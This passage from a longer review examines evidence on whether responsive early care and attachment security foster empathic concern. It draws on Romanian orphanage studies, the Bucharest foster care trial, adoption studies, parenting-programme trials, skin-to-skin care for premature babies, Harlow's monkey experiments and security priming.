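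Among younger children, the association seems to depend less on questionnaires. Kestenbaum and colleagues found it by observing both attachment and behaviour, and Deneault and colleagues found no study feature that reliably changed its size. However, several of the null results for toddlers and siblings come from studies that used the Strange Situation. Observational evidence supports a small average link between early security and later prosocial behaviour, and a less certain link between security and concern itself.

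Self-reports also raise doubts about whether security has a special connection with empathy. In a study of 148 American adolescents, attachment correlated at .17 with empathy, but at .26 with guilt, .30 with emotion regulation and .33 with forgiveness. Security may go with a broad set of social and emotional strengths, including empathy. Alternatively, adolescents who see their families favourably may also see themselves favourably.

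### What a security classification captures

Shaver and colleagues consider two ways sensitive care, security and concern could be related. Sensitive care may make a child secure, and security may then make her more concerned for others. Alternatively, sensitive care may produce security and concern separately, so that secure children are more caring even if security has no effect of its own.

Madigan and colleagues found a pooled correlation of .25 between sensitivity and security, and the pooled correlation between security and prosocial behaviour is .19. If care affected prosocial behaviour only through security, the correlation between care and prosocial behaviour should therefore be roughly .05, the product of the two. This is much smaller than the correlation of .27 (ignoring the sign) between sensitivity to distress and callous-unemotional traits in the Wirral study, where attachment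 did not explain the link. So if care does reduce such traits, most of its effect probably does not operate through anything the Strange Situation measures.

The second model has the opposite problem. If sensitivity were the only reason secure children are more prosocial, it would have to correlate at .76 with prosocial behaviour to produce the observed .19 (.25 × .76 = .19). Nobody has found a correlation close to that. With a more realistic correlation of .27, sensitivity would account for only about .07 of the .19. The rest could come from an effect of security itself, inherited temperament, or parts of care that a short observation misses.

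These calculations are approximate because they combine different outcomes and ignore measurement error, but they suggest that a security classification is a rough measure of the care that matters for concern. It misses much of the difference between caregivers and probably also reflects other things, such as the child's temperament. A weak link between security and empathy is therefore poor evidence that care has little effect. Even if the link were strong, comforting might not be the reason for it.

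The classification is even harder to interpret for children who have never had a steady caregiver, some of whom develop attachment disorders that the usual categories were not designed to describe.

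## Children reared in institutions

Institutional rearing means upbringing in large group care with few, changing caregivers. A baby in a large orphanage gets as hungry and frightened as any other baby, but when she cries, a different person may come each time, or nobody may come. Her needs are less closely tied to care than they would be in an ordinary family. If having needs were enough for empathic concern to develop, otherwise healthy children from institutions should show about as much of it as other children. They should show less if concern depends on relational history, and moving them into families should then help.

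Most of what psychologists know about how a lack of care affects children comes from Romania, where government policy filled institutions with children. They cannot deprive children of care in experiments, as they once did with infant monkeys.

### Daily care in the Romanian institutions

*Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) describes how so many Romanian children ended up in institutions. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who came to power in 1965, wanted a larger workforce. His government banned abortion and contraception, expected women to have at least four or five children, and docked the pay of those who did not. Many families could not afford the children they had. When the regime fell in 1989, more than 170,000 children were living in overcrowded state institutions.

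Conditions then ranged from "poor to appalling", according to *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*. Children got little or no personal attention or stimulation, and food and hygiene were bad. By 2001, foreign aid had brought toys and playgrounds to most institutions, but care was still impersonal.

Zeanah and his colleagues describe a standard unit at St Catherine's, the oldest and largest institution for young children in Bucharest. The unit housed 12 infants and 24 toddlers and preschoolers. All the children woke at 6.30, napped from one to three, and went to bed at eight. At meals, a caregiver fed several children in turn, a bite at a time, and rarely spoke. Staff usually watched the children play without joining in. Caregivers worked in three shifts a day, and a child might meet 17 members of staff in a week.

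Staff fed, washed and changed all the children at set times, so the care a child received depended little on whether she cried. Both the regulation account and the copying account would predict that children raised this way have difficulty developing empathic concern, because a child can hardly learn to calm down with an adult's help, or learn how to comfort someone, if adults seldom respond to her distress.

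### The Bucharest foster care trial

Earlier researchers had compared children who left institutions with children who stayed. In a London study that began in the late 1960s, Barbara Tizard found that children adopted from residential nurseries between the ages of two and four did better on almost every measure than those who remained. But adoptive parents may have chosen the healthiest or friendliest children, and friendlier toddlers may be more likely to comfort a crying child later on, whether or not they were adopted.

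The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning half of its 136 children to foster care and half to care as usual. The researchers had screened 187 young children from all six of the city's institutions for that age group and excluded 51 for medical reasons. The children in the study were about 22 months old on average and had spent an average of 89% of their lives in an institution.

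Random assignment deals with the main weakness of the long-term family studies. The two groups should have been similar on average in their genes, their mothers' pregnancies and their temperaments. The children also did not inherit genes from their foster parents, so shared genes cannot explain a link between the foster parents' care and how the children turned out.

Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and trained 60 families and paid them salaries. Social workers supported the families afterwards. The researchers justified leaving half the children in institutions by arguing that all of the children would have stayed there without the project. They also promised not to interfere if a family place became available for any child.

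That promise reduced the contrast between the groups. Within about two years, 26 of the children assigned to usual care had left their institutions for their birth families, adoptive parents or government foster homes. By age 18, all but 13 of the group had lived in a family. The researchers still compared the children according to their original assignment, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but tends to make an effect look smaller than it was for children who stayed in institutions.

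The project also followed 72 Bucharest children who had never lived in an institution. Comparisons with them are less informative because children were not randomly assigned to live in institutions. For example, the children in institutions had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, so some of their later difficulties may have begun before they were neglected.

#### Callous-unemotional traits at age 12

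*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) covers 95 of the randomised children and 50 of the never-institutionalised ones, at an average age of 12 years and nine months. Parents or other caregivers rated the children's callous-unemotional traits. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for the full range of scores and for a cut-off two standard deviations above the sample's average.

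| Comparison | Full range of scores | Scores above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Any history of institutional care, compared with none | Higher | No significant difference |
| Usual care, compared with foster care | No significant difference | 7.20 times as likely |

It may seem contradictory that children in usual care were seven times as likely to have very high scores when the two groups did not differ on the full scale. But this can happen if one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose both groups have the same average, and the standard deviation is 1.2 in usual care and 0.8 in foster care. If both follow a bell curve, the shares scoring more than 2 points above the average are:

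usual care: 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 standard deviations above average, which 4.8% of children exceed

foster care: 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 standard deviations above average, which 0.6% of children exceed

The first share is nearly eight times the second. In this example, foster care makes little difference to a typical child but prevents a few from becoming extremely callous.

Either foster care mainly helped the children at greatest risk, or chance exaggerated the ratio. If foster care had instead lowered every child's score by a similar amount, it would have had to lower scores by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce a ratio of 7.2. A study of 95 children would almost certainly have detected a difference that large in the averages.

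Chance could easily have done so, because very few children score that high. On a bell curve, only about 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average, or two or three children out of 95. Real scores on these questionnaires tend to bunch at the low end, so the number was probably somewhat larger. If, for example, seven of 47 children in usual care and one of 48 in foster care were above the cut-off, the ratio would be about seven, and one more foster child above the cut-off would halve it. The result is therefore some evidence that foster care made extreme scores rarer, but a poor estimate of how much rarer.

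Humphreys and her colleagues found a stronger effect in boys, who scored significantly lower on these traits when assigned to foster care than when assigned to usual care. If foster care helped boys but did little for girls, that could also explain why the full range of scores showed no significant difference overall. Boys tend to start with higher scores, which leaves more room for improvement. But none of the main theories of how care produces concern predicts that it should matter mostly for boys, and the analysis probably included only about 50 boys. Another trial would need to find the same pattern before anyone could rely on it.

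#### Responsiveness to distress, but not warmth

To learn what about foster care helped, the researchers also filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and rated the caregivers' warmth and responses to distress, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Among boys, responsiveness to distress at 42 months statistically explained the effect of foster care on callous-unemotional traits at age 12, while warmth did not. Wright and colleagues point out that this matches Davidov and Grusec's finding about empathy in ordinary families.

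This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups, because the researchers randomised where the children lived but not how responsive each caregiver was. A boy who calms down easily may make his caregiver look responsive and also grow up less callous. The ratings at age 12 could also be biased, because a foster mother who has raised a boy for ten years may describe him more generously than a member of staff would.

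Besides comforting, foster care gave the children people to talk to, things to do and a stable home, and their IQs rose. Any of these changes could have lowered their scores, so the case that comforting in particular did so depends on the mediation result in boys.

Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* presented the trial as the first to show that an intervention can prevent the precursors of psychopathy. That headline overstates what a study of 12-year-olds can show. Pasalich and colleagues stress that these traits can change during childhood and do not necessarily lead to psychopathy in adults.

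Even so, the trial is among the best evidence that care affects something close to empathic concern. Both groups had spent most of their first two years in institutions. The foster children moved at an age when many infants already comfort others, so if foster care did make them less callous, care can help even when it starts late.

Follow-ups at age 16 have measured outcomes other than empathy or concern. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster care group was less irritable than the usual care group. *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure* linked foster care to differences in two areas of the brain's outer layer, and the quality of early caregiving statistically explained part of that link. Both suggest that the effects of early care can last into adolescence.

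### Romanian children adopted into British families

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, mostly soon after the communist regime fell. It compared them with 52 children adopted within the UK before the age of six months, none of whom had suffered early deprivation. All but 21 of the Romanian children had lived in institutions, for between a few weeks and 43 months.

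Most of the children had entered an institution in their first months of life, so the length of their stay presumably depended a good deal on their age when foreigners began adopting. This makes the study more informative than one in which the most appealing children leave first, although assignment was not random. Nearly all the children later had good homes, so the study mainly tests whether the effects of early deprivation persist after years of better care.

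For *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) sent questionnaires to the families shortly after the children turned 15. Parents and adolescents each rated 24 statements from 0 to 3, giving a possible total of 0 to 72. Parents' ratings averaged 26.1, and the adolescents' self-ratings averaged 20.4. Pasalich and colleagues compared these averages with thresholds from later research (21 for parents' ratings and 24 for self-ratings). On average, the adolescents had elevated callous–unemotional traits according to their parents' ratings but not their own.

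The teenagers' and parents' ratings correlated at .57, so they shared about a third of their variance. A callous teenager may not notice, or may prefer not to say, how little he reacts to other people, and a parent may mistake awkwardness for indifference. Kumsta and his colleagues saw no clear reason to prefer one source over the other.

They also compared the highest-scoring fifth with everyone else and found no significant difference in time spent in institutions (*p* = .08). This is weak evidence that length of stay made no difference, because the result was not far from significance and dividing the sample into two groups discards a lot of information.

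The relationship may also be nonlinear. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) report that several other problems became much more common after six months in an institution, but increased little with each further month. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* likewise describes children who spent less than six months there as largely unaffected. If callous-unemotional traits follow the same pattern, a child who stayed for 40 months would be little worse off than one who stayed for 12. It would also mean that a child can go without much individual care for the first few months and still develop well if a family then takes over.

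Kumsta and colleagues concluded that institutional deprivation can produce callous-unemotional traits, and that genes probably had little influence on these traits in this group. They did not test the influence of genes directly. Their evidence for an unusual kind of callousness is also modest. Of the 22 adolescents with high parent-rated scores and a full psychiatric assessment, 19 (86%) did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. In a large British survey, about 75% of children with high callous-unemotional traits did not have it either.

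The high scorers had an average IQ of 89, compared with 98 for the rest, and more of them had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A restless teenager who finds school difficult may score higher partly because he does not seem to work hard.

### Attachment disorders and autistic-like behaviour

Some children from institutions have social problems that are easy to mistake for a lack of concern. Psychiatrists recognise two attachment disorders, both associated with severe early neglect. A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely looks for comfort when upset and hardly responds when someone offers it. A child with disinhibited social engagement disorder approaches strangers as if she knew them, and may climb onto a visitor's lap or walk off with him. Among the Romanian adoptees, indiscriminately friendly six-year-olds had experienced an average of 22 months of deprivation,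 compared with 11 months for those with no signs of an attachment disorder.

Twenty-eight of the adoptees had marked autistic features as children, a pattern the researchers called quasi-autism. All of them had experienced more than six months of deprivation. They differed somewhat from other autistic children in that they were unusually willing to approach people and had fewer problems with communication, though they often had very intense interests.

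Quasi-autism and overfamiliarity with strangers could each raise a child's score for callousness. A child with quasi-autism may not realise that his mother is upset, which is a problem with cognitive empathy. An overfamiliar child may hug anyone who comes to the door, so her parents may doubt that her affection means much. In both cases, parents could easily answer that the child does not care about others' feelings, when the child might care a good deal once she understood what was wrong.

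Pasalich and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Among 15-year-olds who had spent at least six months in institutions, those with quasi-autism or disinhibited attachment received higher callous-unemotional scores from their parents. Parent-rated scores were also higher for adolescents with any of four problems common after deprivation (these two, inattention and low IQ) than for equally deprived adolescents with none. The adolescents' own ratings showed no such difference.

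The same results would occur if deprivation had damaged both social understanding and concern in the same children. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could stage an injury, explain to the child exactly what had happened, and see whether the child tried to help. The explanation should much improve the response of a child who misses social cues, but not that of a callous child.

The two attachment disorders may also differ in how closely they relate to callousness. In a clinical study of 20 children with attachment problems, all 15 who had both disorders showed callous-unemotional traits, while none of the five with only the disinhibited disorder did. One plausible explanation is that children who have given up on being comforted offer little comfort to others. Reactive attachment disorder itself also includes showing little emotion and responding little to others, so clinicians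 may partly have counted the same behaviour twice.

Follow-up into adulthood gives another reason to be cautious about calling these adoptees cold. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared 26 adoptees who had shown quasi-autism with 75 who had not, all of whom had experienced more than six months of deprivation. The quasi-autism group was much less likely to have ever had a romantic relationship (57% compared with 86%). But when the young adults rated trust, communication and anger in their relationship with their adoptive mother, the quasi-autism group averaged 104 and the other group 92. These ratings do not measure concern directly, but they do not suggest a general indifference to people.

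### Foster care and other kinds of alternative care

Most children who cannot live with their parents are not in institutions like those in Romania. Pasalich and colleagues searched for studies of callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits among children and young people who had been in any kind of alternative care, including foster homes, relatives' homes and small residential units. They found 22 studies, half of which concerned foster care or care by relatives. Seven used the same two Romanian samples, so the evidence is less varied than it would be if each study had used a different sample.

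On average, people who had been in alternative care had higher levels of these traits. In a Spanish study, the average foster child scored higher than 80% of boys and 85% of girls in a community sample. But the two studies that tested whether the traits rose with time in care, including Kumsta and colleagues', found no significant link.

Care itself may not be the cause. Authorities often remove children because their parents abused or neglected them, and some of those parents may have passed on a disposition to callousness. Difficult children are also more likely to wear out their foster parents and have to move again. None of the studies measured the children's traits before they entered care, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

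Pasalich and his colleagues suggest that some children only appear callous because they have learned to shut down their emotions after abuse or loss. Evidence from American foster care partly supports this. Adolescents there who scored higher on callous-unemotional traits also tended to be more anxious, depressed and lonely, which one would not expect of people who feel very little. However, high scorers among the Romanian adoptees had no more anxiety or depression than the other adoptees, so emotional numbing may be more common after abuse than after a life with hardly any care.

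The review found only one other trial that tried to reduce the traits. Adolescents in foster care took a six-week compassion course that included mindfulness exercises, but afterwards they rated themselves no less callous than a group on the waiting list. The researchers could not use the parents' ratings because of an error in collecting them. The course was also a much smaller change than moving to a new family.

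The studies in the review used questionnaires, interviews and psychopathy checklists, none of which involved watching a child respond to someone in distress. Pasalich and colleagues acknowledge that many children who have been in alternative care have normal empathy and behave prosocially, but few researchers have studied what helps them do so.

#### More days in care and more prosocial behaviour

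One study of adopted children appears to point the other way. In *Early adversity predicts adoptees’ enduring emotional and behavioral problems in childhood*, Paine, Fahey and colleagues (2020) followed 96 children in Wales for four years after they joined their adoptive families. The children had spent an average of 523 days with their birth parents and 537 days in care. Adoptive parents rated children who had been in care for longer as slightly more prosocial.

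But "care" here mostly meant living with foster parents, who can respond to a child individually. Paine and her colleagues suggest that the move gave maltreated children a safe home with more sensitive adults. If so, the finding supports the view that being cared for builds concern for others, and the apparent conflict arises because "care" can refer to both foster homes and orphanages.

The effect was also very small. Each extra day in care was associated with a rise of about 0.001 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or less than half a point per year. The unadjusted correlation between days in care and prosocial behaviour was only .02.

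The difference may be due to age. A child's age at adoption is roughly the time she spent with her birth parents plus the time she spent in care. The analysis held time with birth parents constant but did not adjust separately for age. Of two children who had each spent a year with their birth parents, the one with more time in care would usually be older. The children became more prosocial over the four years of the study, so the older child might have scored higher even if foster care had no effect.

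### Hardship and empathy more generally

Speidel and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies of early adversity, in which 19 of 46 results linked adversity with less empathy and 15 linked it with more. If adversity made no difference, and each study had tested for a link once at the usual 5% level, only about two of the 46 results should have shown a link in either direction, rather than 34. Selective publication could account for some of these links, but probably not all. It seems more likely that adversity reduces empathy in some circumstances and increases it in others.

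One possible reason is that the studies measured different kinds of empathy. A child with a violent father may become very quick to notice anger or fear in other people. She could score high on a test of recognising emotions, or on a questionnaire about sharing them, without being more inclined to help. Older children may also have had more adverse experiences and be more prosocial simply because of their age. In Paine and colleagues' study, children with more adverse experiences were slightly more prosocial (*r* = .14), but they were also considerably older.

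Another possibility is that adversity affects children differently depending on whether someone helps them through it. If two girls go hungry, and one has a devoted grandmother to comfort her while the other has nobody, researchers who count hardships would put them in the same group. The received-care view predicts that the girls will differ in concern, so grouping them together could produce the kind of inconsistent results that the review found. The view that needs are enough does not predict a difference, unless facing hardship alone disrupts the second girl's development in other ways.

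Neglect does not always predict callousness, though. Pasalich and colleagues describe a study of young Canadian women with a history of foster care, in which those who scored high for psychopathy were more likely to have had abusive fathers, but parental neglect predicted low scores. Because all the women had been in foster care, those with neglectful parents may have escaped something worse. Any theory in which missing care is the main cause of callousness still has to explain this finding.

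Children from the same institutions turn out very differently. Romanian adoptees with and without quasi-autism, for example, had spent almost the same time in institutions, about 19 months on average. Genes and adoptive homes may partly explain the differences, but the children may also have received unequal care in the institutions. Zeanah and colleagues criticise the adoption studies for having no information about how individual children lived before they left. Researchers who met a child years later in England would not have known, for instance, if a night nurse had favoured him and picked him up whenever he cried.

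## Experiments that change care or the sense of security

Experimenters can decide who gets more care, so they do not have to guess what care a child received. The Bucharest foster care trial made the largest change by giving children new caregivers. Other experimenters have coached parents, placed premature babies on their mothers' skin, or briefly reminded adults of someone who comforts them. In studies of monkeys, they have taken mothers away altogether.

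### Coaching parents

Trials of an American programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, come close to testing whether comforting children builds their concern for others. The programme is for foster parents and for parents whose young children are at risk of neglect or abuse. A coach holds ten sessions at the family's home and comments while parent and child are together. One of the main lessons is to comfort an upset child even if the child turns away or seems not to want it. Most trials compare the programme with home visits about children's learning and language, so that both groups get similar attention.

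The coaching changes parents and can also change children's attachment. *Adapting an Evidence-Based Home Visiting Intervention for Mothers With Opioid Dependence* lists a trial with 96 foster mothers, in which those who had the coaching became more sensitive than the comparison group. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* describes a trial with 120 parents and children at risk of maltreatment. In the Strange Situation, children whose parents had the coaching were less often disorganised and more often secure.

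Results for children's behaviour are less consistent. According to *Effectiveness of Attachment-Based Interventions for Maltreated Children's Well-Being*, toddlers in the programme had fewer behaviour problems than other toddlers, but infants did not. Eight years later, the groups no longer differed in behaviour problems or in how well the children could control their impulses. Children who had been in the programme did generally have lower heart rates and stress hormone levels during stressful moments with their parents. These lower levels are promising under the regulation account, but none of these outcomes measures concern for others.

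The same gap exists for a Dutch programme that uses video feedback. A visitor films parent and child at home, then plays the recording and points out how the child signalled and how the parent responded. *Efficacy of the Video-feedback Intervention to promote Positive Parenting and Sensitive Discipline* cites a meta-analysis in which the programme raised parents' average sensitivity by 0.47 standard deviations relative to a comparison group (*d* = 0.47).

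In *A Brief Home-Based Parenting Intervention to Reduce Behavior Problems in Young Children*, one- and two-year-olds whose parents received video feedback showed fewer behaviour problems than those whose families received usual care (*d* = 0.20). A difference of that size could mean tantrums once or twice a week instead of every day. Euser, Vrijhof and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 202 families in *Video-feedback promotes sensitive limit-setting in parents of twin preschoolers* and found that the programme made parents better at setting limits sensitively. In *Changes in Prosocial Behaviors Among Children With Behavioral Problems*, Masiran, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers testing parenting programmes examine children's prosocial behaviour less often than their behaviour problems.

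#### How large an effect to expect

Even if researchers had measured concern in all these trials, they might well have missed an effect. In the Wirral study, a mother who was one standard deviation more sensitive to distress had a child who scored about 0.20 standard deviations lower on callous-unemotional traits. If that whole association is causal, and a programme raises sensitivity by 0.47 standard deviations, the expected change in the child is:

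0.47 × 0.20 = 0.094 standard deviations

A trial would need about 1,800 children in each group to detect a difference that small four times out of five. None of the trials above was close to that size. The true effect could be larger, because the Wirral coders saw only a few minutes of mild crying, and because care may matter more in families where it is very poor. It could also be zero if shared genes explain the association.

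*Does pre-COVID impulsive behaviour predict adherence to hygiene and social distancing measures* describes a South African trial in which 220 women received a programme to improve parenting and attachment, from pregnancy until six months after the birth, and 229 received the usual services. The researchers found no effects when the children were 13. This null result is hard to interpret because, even if every family had stayed in the study, the trial would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.094 standard deviations.

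#### Therapy for children with callous-unemotional traits

Some researchers have measured callous-unemotional traits and empathy as part of treating children who scored high on those traits. They used parent-child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches the parent during play, first in warmth and then in consistent discipline. A version adapted for these children puts more emphasis on warm, emotionally responsive parenting and on rewards. It also teaches the children emotional skills, so any improvement may not be due to the parents' warmth.

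Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2019) reported in *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits* that children's callous-unemotional traits fell and their empathy rose after the therapy, with effects of 0.7 to 2.0 standard deviations across their measures. These effects are very large, but every family received the therapy, so the study can't show how much the children would have changed without it.

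Some improvement is likely even if a treatment does nothing, because parents tend to seek help when a child's problems are at their worst. Suppose children enter treatment scoring two standard deviations above the general average, and ratings on two occasions correlate at .7. Without treatment, their expected average the second time is .7 × 2 = 1.4, a drop of 0.6 standard deviations. That is close to the smallest effect Kimonis and her colleagues reported, but well below the largest.

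A later study of the adapted therapy, *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*, found that callous-unemotional traits improved but affective empathy did not. Again, all the families had the therapy, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The children may have become more obedient, and so seemed less callous to their parents, without being more moved when someone cried. Or they may have come to care more about others without sharing their feelings.

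*Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 43 families of children aged three to seven. One group had the adapted therapy and the other had the standard version, so here too there was no untreated group. In the three months after treatment ended, children who had the standard version lost more of their improvement in conduct problems (*d* = 0.4 to 0.7). Medical Xpress (2022) reports that improvements in prosocial behaviour also lasted better with the adapted version. This suggests that the additions are worth having, but the trial did not test whether responsive care creates empathic concern.

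Children with high callous-unemotional scores may also be among the hardest to help. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* cites a review of 20 studies, 18 of which suggested that people with high scores respond less well to treatment. It also describes two randomised trials of parent training in which scores for psychopathy or callous-unemotional traits fell a lot during treatment. However, a before-and-after comparison lacks the main advantage of a randomised trial, which is comparison with a control group.

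### Skin-to-skin contact after premature birth

Premature babies in incubators may go for weeks with hardly any full-body contact with their mothers. In the late 1990s, the Israeli psychologist Ruth Feldman and her colleagues studied the effects of adding skin-to-skin contact to their hospital care. *Developmental Cascades Link Maternal–Newborn Skin-to-Skin Contact with Young Adults’ Psychological Symptoms* (Ulmer-Yaniv, Yirmiya and colleagues, 2023) describes the original group of 146 infants, who weighed 1,270 grams on average. For 14 consecutive days, nurses took 73 of them out of their incubators for at least an hour a day and placed them between their mothers' breasts. The other 73 had standard incubator care.

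The researchers did not assign mothers at random, because they thought it unethical to deny some of them contact with their babies. (The 2023 paper says in one place that randomisation was possible, but explains elsewhere why it was not feasible.) Instead, they matched each infant in the contact group by sex, birth weight, medical risk and family background with an infant from another hospital. Few mothers had heard of the method at the time, and only two of those invited to try it refused, so the mothers in the contact group were probably not unusually devoted. The hospitals may still have differed in other ways that affected the babies.

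Ulmer Yaniv, Salomon and colleagues followed these children and a full-term group until they were about 20 (*Synchronous caregiving from birth to adulthood tunes humans' social brain*, 2021). On four occasions, coders watched each mother and child together and rated their synchrony, meaning how well they adapted to each other, took turns and shared a good mood. In infancy, the skin-to-skin pairs were more synchronous than the incubator pairs but less so than the full-term pairs. By adulthood, the skin-to-skin pairs had caught up with the full-term pairs, while the incubator pairs remained behind.

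#### The brain scans

At about 20, the participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at photographs of people in joyful, sad or distressing situations. A caption might explain that someone had just lost an important sports competition. The researchers told participants to imagine themselves in that person's place. They then compared the patterns of activity that different emotions produced in the same part of the brain:

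dissimilarity = 1 − *r*

where *r* is the correlation between two patterns. If the patterns for joy and sadness in one region correlate at .6, their dissimilarity is .4. A high figure means that the region responds differently to different emotions.

The researchers used 18 participants to locate the relevant regions and tested their predictions on the other 78. The three groups did not differ in dissimilarity (*p* = .26), so skin-to-skin contact had no detectable overall effect on this measure. However, people who had shown more synchrony with their mothers over the years showed more dissimilarity in two regions involved in emotion, the amygdala and the insula. Synchrony accounted for about 7% and 11% of the remaining variation in these regions. It did not reliably predict dissimilarity in the other two regions tested.

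Ulmer Yaniv and colleagues conclude that contact improved synchrony, which in turn influenced the brain. But synchrony and brain responses were only correlated. A child who is naturally good at reading people would have smoother interactions with his mother and might also have more distinct brain responses. The synchrony score also includes an interaction recorded within weeks of the scan, when the child had grown up and was contributing half of the conversation.

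Responding differently to joy and sadness also falls short of empathic concern, since a bully needs to tell the two apart to know whether he has upset his victim.

The study provides less evidence about behaviour. At about 12, the children had answered questions about four dilemmas, such as whether to go to a party or stop and help an injured person. Those who had been more in tune with their mothers showed more understanding of other people's needs in their answers (*r* = .32). This is again a correlation with synchrony rather than a difference between the groups, and it concerns what the children thought someone should do. The researchers did not test empathic behaviour in early adulthood, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

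The 2023 paper follows up 80 of the premature children as young adults. It found only indirect links between the contact and their anxiety, depression, hormones and immunity. For example, mothers who had held their babies were less anxious and depressed, which may have improved the care they gave for years afterwards. Fourteen hours of contact are unlikely to have much direct effect 20 years later, but they might matter if they helped mother and baby get off to a better start.

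*Community initiated kangaroo mother care and early child development* describes a randomised trial in Colombia in which premature babies who had skin-to-skin care in hospital were less aggressive and less hyperactive as young adults. The lower aggression could reflect more concern for others or better self-control.

### Monkeys reared without mothers

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin ran experiments on rhesus monkeys that nobody could run on children. They took infants from their mothers at birth and raised some in bare wire cages, where they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. They kept others in complete isolation for three, six or twelve months. All the infants had enough food and warmth.

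Monkeys isolated for three months were badly frightened when they came out, but most recovered. Those isolated for six months or more clutched themselves, rocked, and could not play or defend themselves among other monkeys. Twelve months of isolation did more damage than six.

Harlow's team also studied how females raised without mothers treated their own young. Few of them would mate, so the researchers restrained some to get them pregnant. Many of these mothers ignored their first infants or pushed them away when they tried to cling. Others bit or crushed theirs, and a few infants died. Not every mother behaved like this. Those who had grown up with other young monkeys did better, and many of the mothers were less harsh with later infants.

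These females had felt hunger and fear, and they strongly desired contact; infants in Harlow's best-known experiments clung for hours to a cloth-covered dummy. The females were still inadequate mothers, which suggests that having needs is not enough to produce care for others. The results fit the copying account, since a monkey who has never been held has had no chance to learn how to hold an infant. They also fit Mikulincer and Shaver's view that fear for oneself can block the caregiving system.

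But isolation removed more than maternal care. The infants also had no one to play with, nothing to explore, and no chance to get used to another animal. A female raised this way may have attacked her first infant because it terrified her by suddenly grabbing hold of her, and later infants would have frightened her less. The benefit of early playmates also suggests that the infants needed company as much as mothering.

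Isolation may also have damaged the monkeys' understanding of others. In 1967, Robert Miller and two colleagues paired monkeys so that one could see a signal that a shock was coming, and the other had a lever that would prevent it but could see only the first monkey's face, on a television screen. Monkeys captured in the wild learned to press the lever when the other looked alarmed, but monkeys raised in isolation did very poorly. An animal that cannot recognise alarm will not respond to it with concern, even if it is capable of concern. The same difficulty arose with the Romanian adoptees who showed quasi-autism.

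The damage was at least partly reversible. In 1972, Stephen Suomi and Harlow reported that they had put monkeys isolated for six months together with normal monkeys about three months younger. The younger monkeys clung to the isolates and tried to play with them, and within about six months the isolates behaved much more normally. This is evidence against the idea that an early period without care permanently destroys social feeling. It also shows that the remedy need not come from a mother or even an adult.

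These experiments are good evidence that a primate needs social experience to become a competent parent, but weaker evidence about human concern. Harlow's team observed how females treated infants clinging to them, not whether they responded to an injured companion. No ordinary home, and hardly any orphanage, isolates a child as completely as Harlow isolated his monkeys. Even if total isolation ruins an animal's capacity to care, the difference between a fairly responsive parent and a very responsive one might have little effect on a child's concern for others.

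### Reminding adults of someone who cares

Security priming changes much less than any of these experiments do. *The Dual Function Model of Attachment Security Priming* distinguishes between security as a lasting trait and as a temporary state that can vary with circumstances. Researchers use priming to try to raise the temporary state and see what follows.

*Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* describes several ways researchers increase participants' sense of security. They may show a Picasso drawing of a mother cradling her baby, or words such as "hug" and "love". They may also ask a participant to name someone who comforts him in times of trouble, and then either flash that name on a screen too quickly for him to notice or ask him to picture the person's face.

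In 2001, Mikulincer and his colleagues published five experiments on how priming a sense of security affects reactions to people in need. Some participants recalled a time when someone had supported them, while others read a story about support or saw a picture or words related to it. Comparison groups got neutral material, pleasant material, or reminders of insecure relationships. The security reminders increased empathy and reduced personal distress. Pleasant material did not have the same effect, so a good mood alone probably does not explain the results.

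Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues went on to test helping in 2005. In two of their experiments, participants watched a young woman do a series of unpleasant tasks and become more and more upset. When she could not bring herself to touch a live tarantula, the experimenter asked participants whether they would take her place. Those who had just seen the name of someone who made them feel secure felt more compassion and were more willing to replace her than those who had seen the name of another person they knew.

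Two further experiments tested whether people were helping for their own benefit. Participants read about a woman in serious trouble. Some expected something else, such as watching a comedy, to lift their mood, and others learned that the woman was unlikely to cheer up whatever anyone did. Both kinds of information made people in the neutral condition less compassionate and less willing to help, but made little difference after security priming. This supports the idea that security increases concern for the other person rather than a wish to feel better oneself.

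The team ran the 2005 experiments in Israel and the United States. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, lists another study with similar results. In the tarantula experiments, though, participants only had to say they would help. Reading a familiar name may also have made them want to live up to that person's opinion of them.

#### Later tests

Psychologists have become more sceptical of priming since 2005, because several well-known effects of other subtle cues did not replicate. Evidence on security priming from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes* (Gillath, Liese and Karantzas, 2025) cites one study in which people who received text messages on three consecutive days felt more secure the day after the last one. A similar study found no effect on felt security, although people became less avoidant for up to a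 week.

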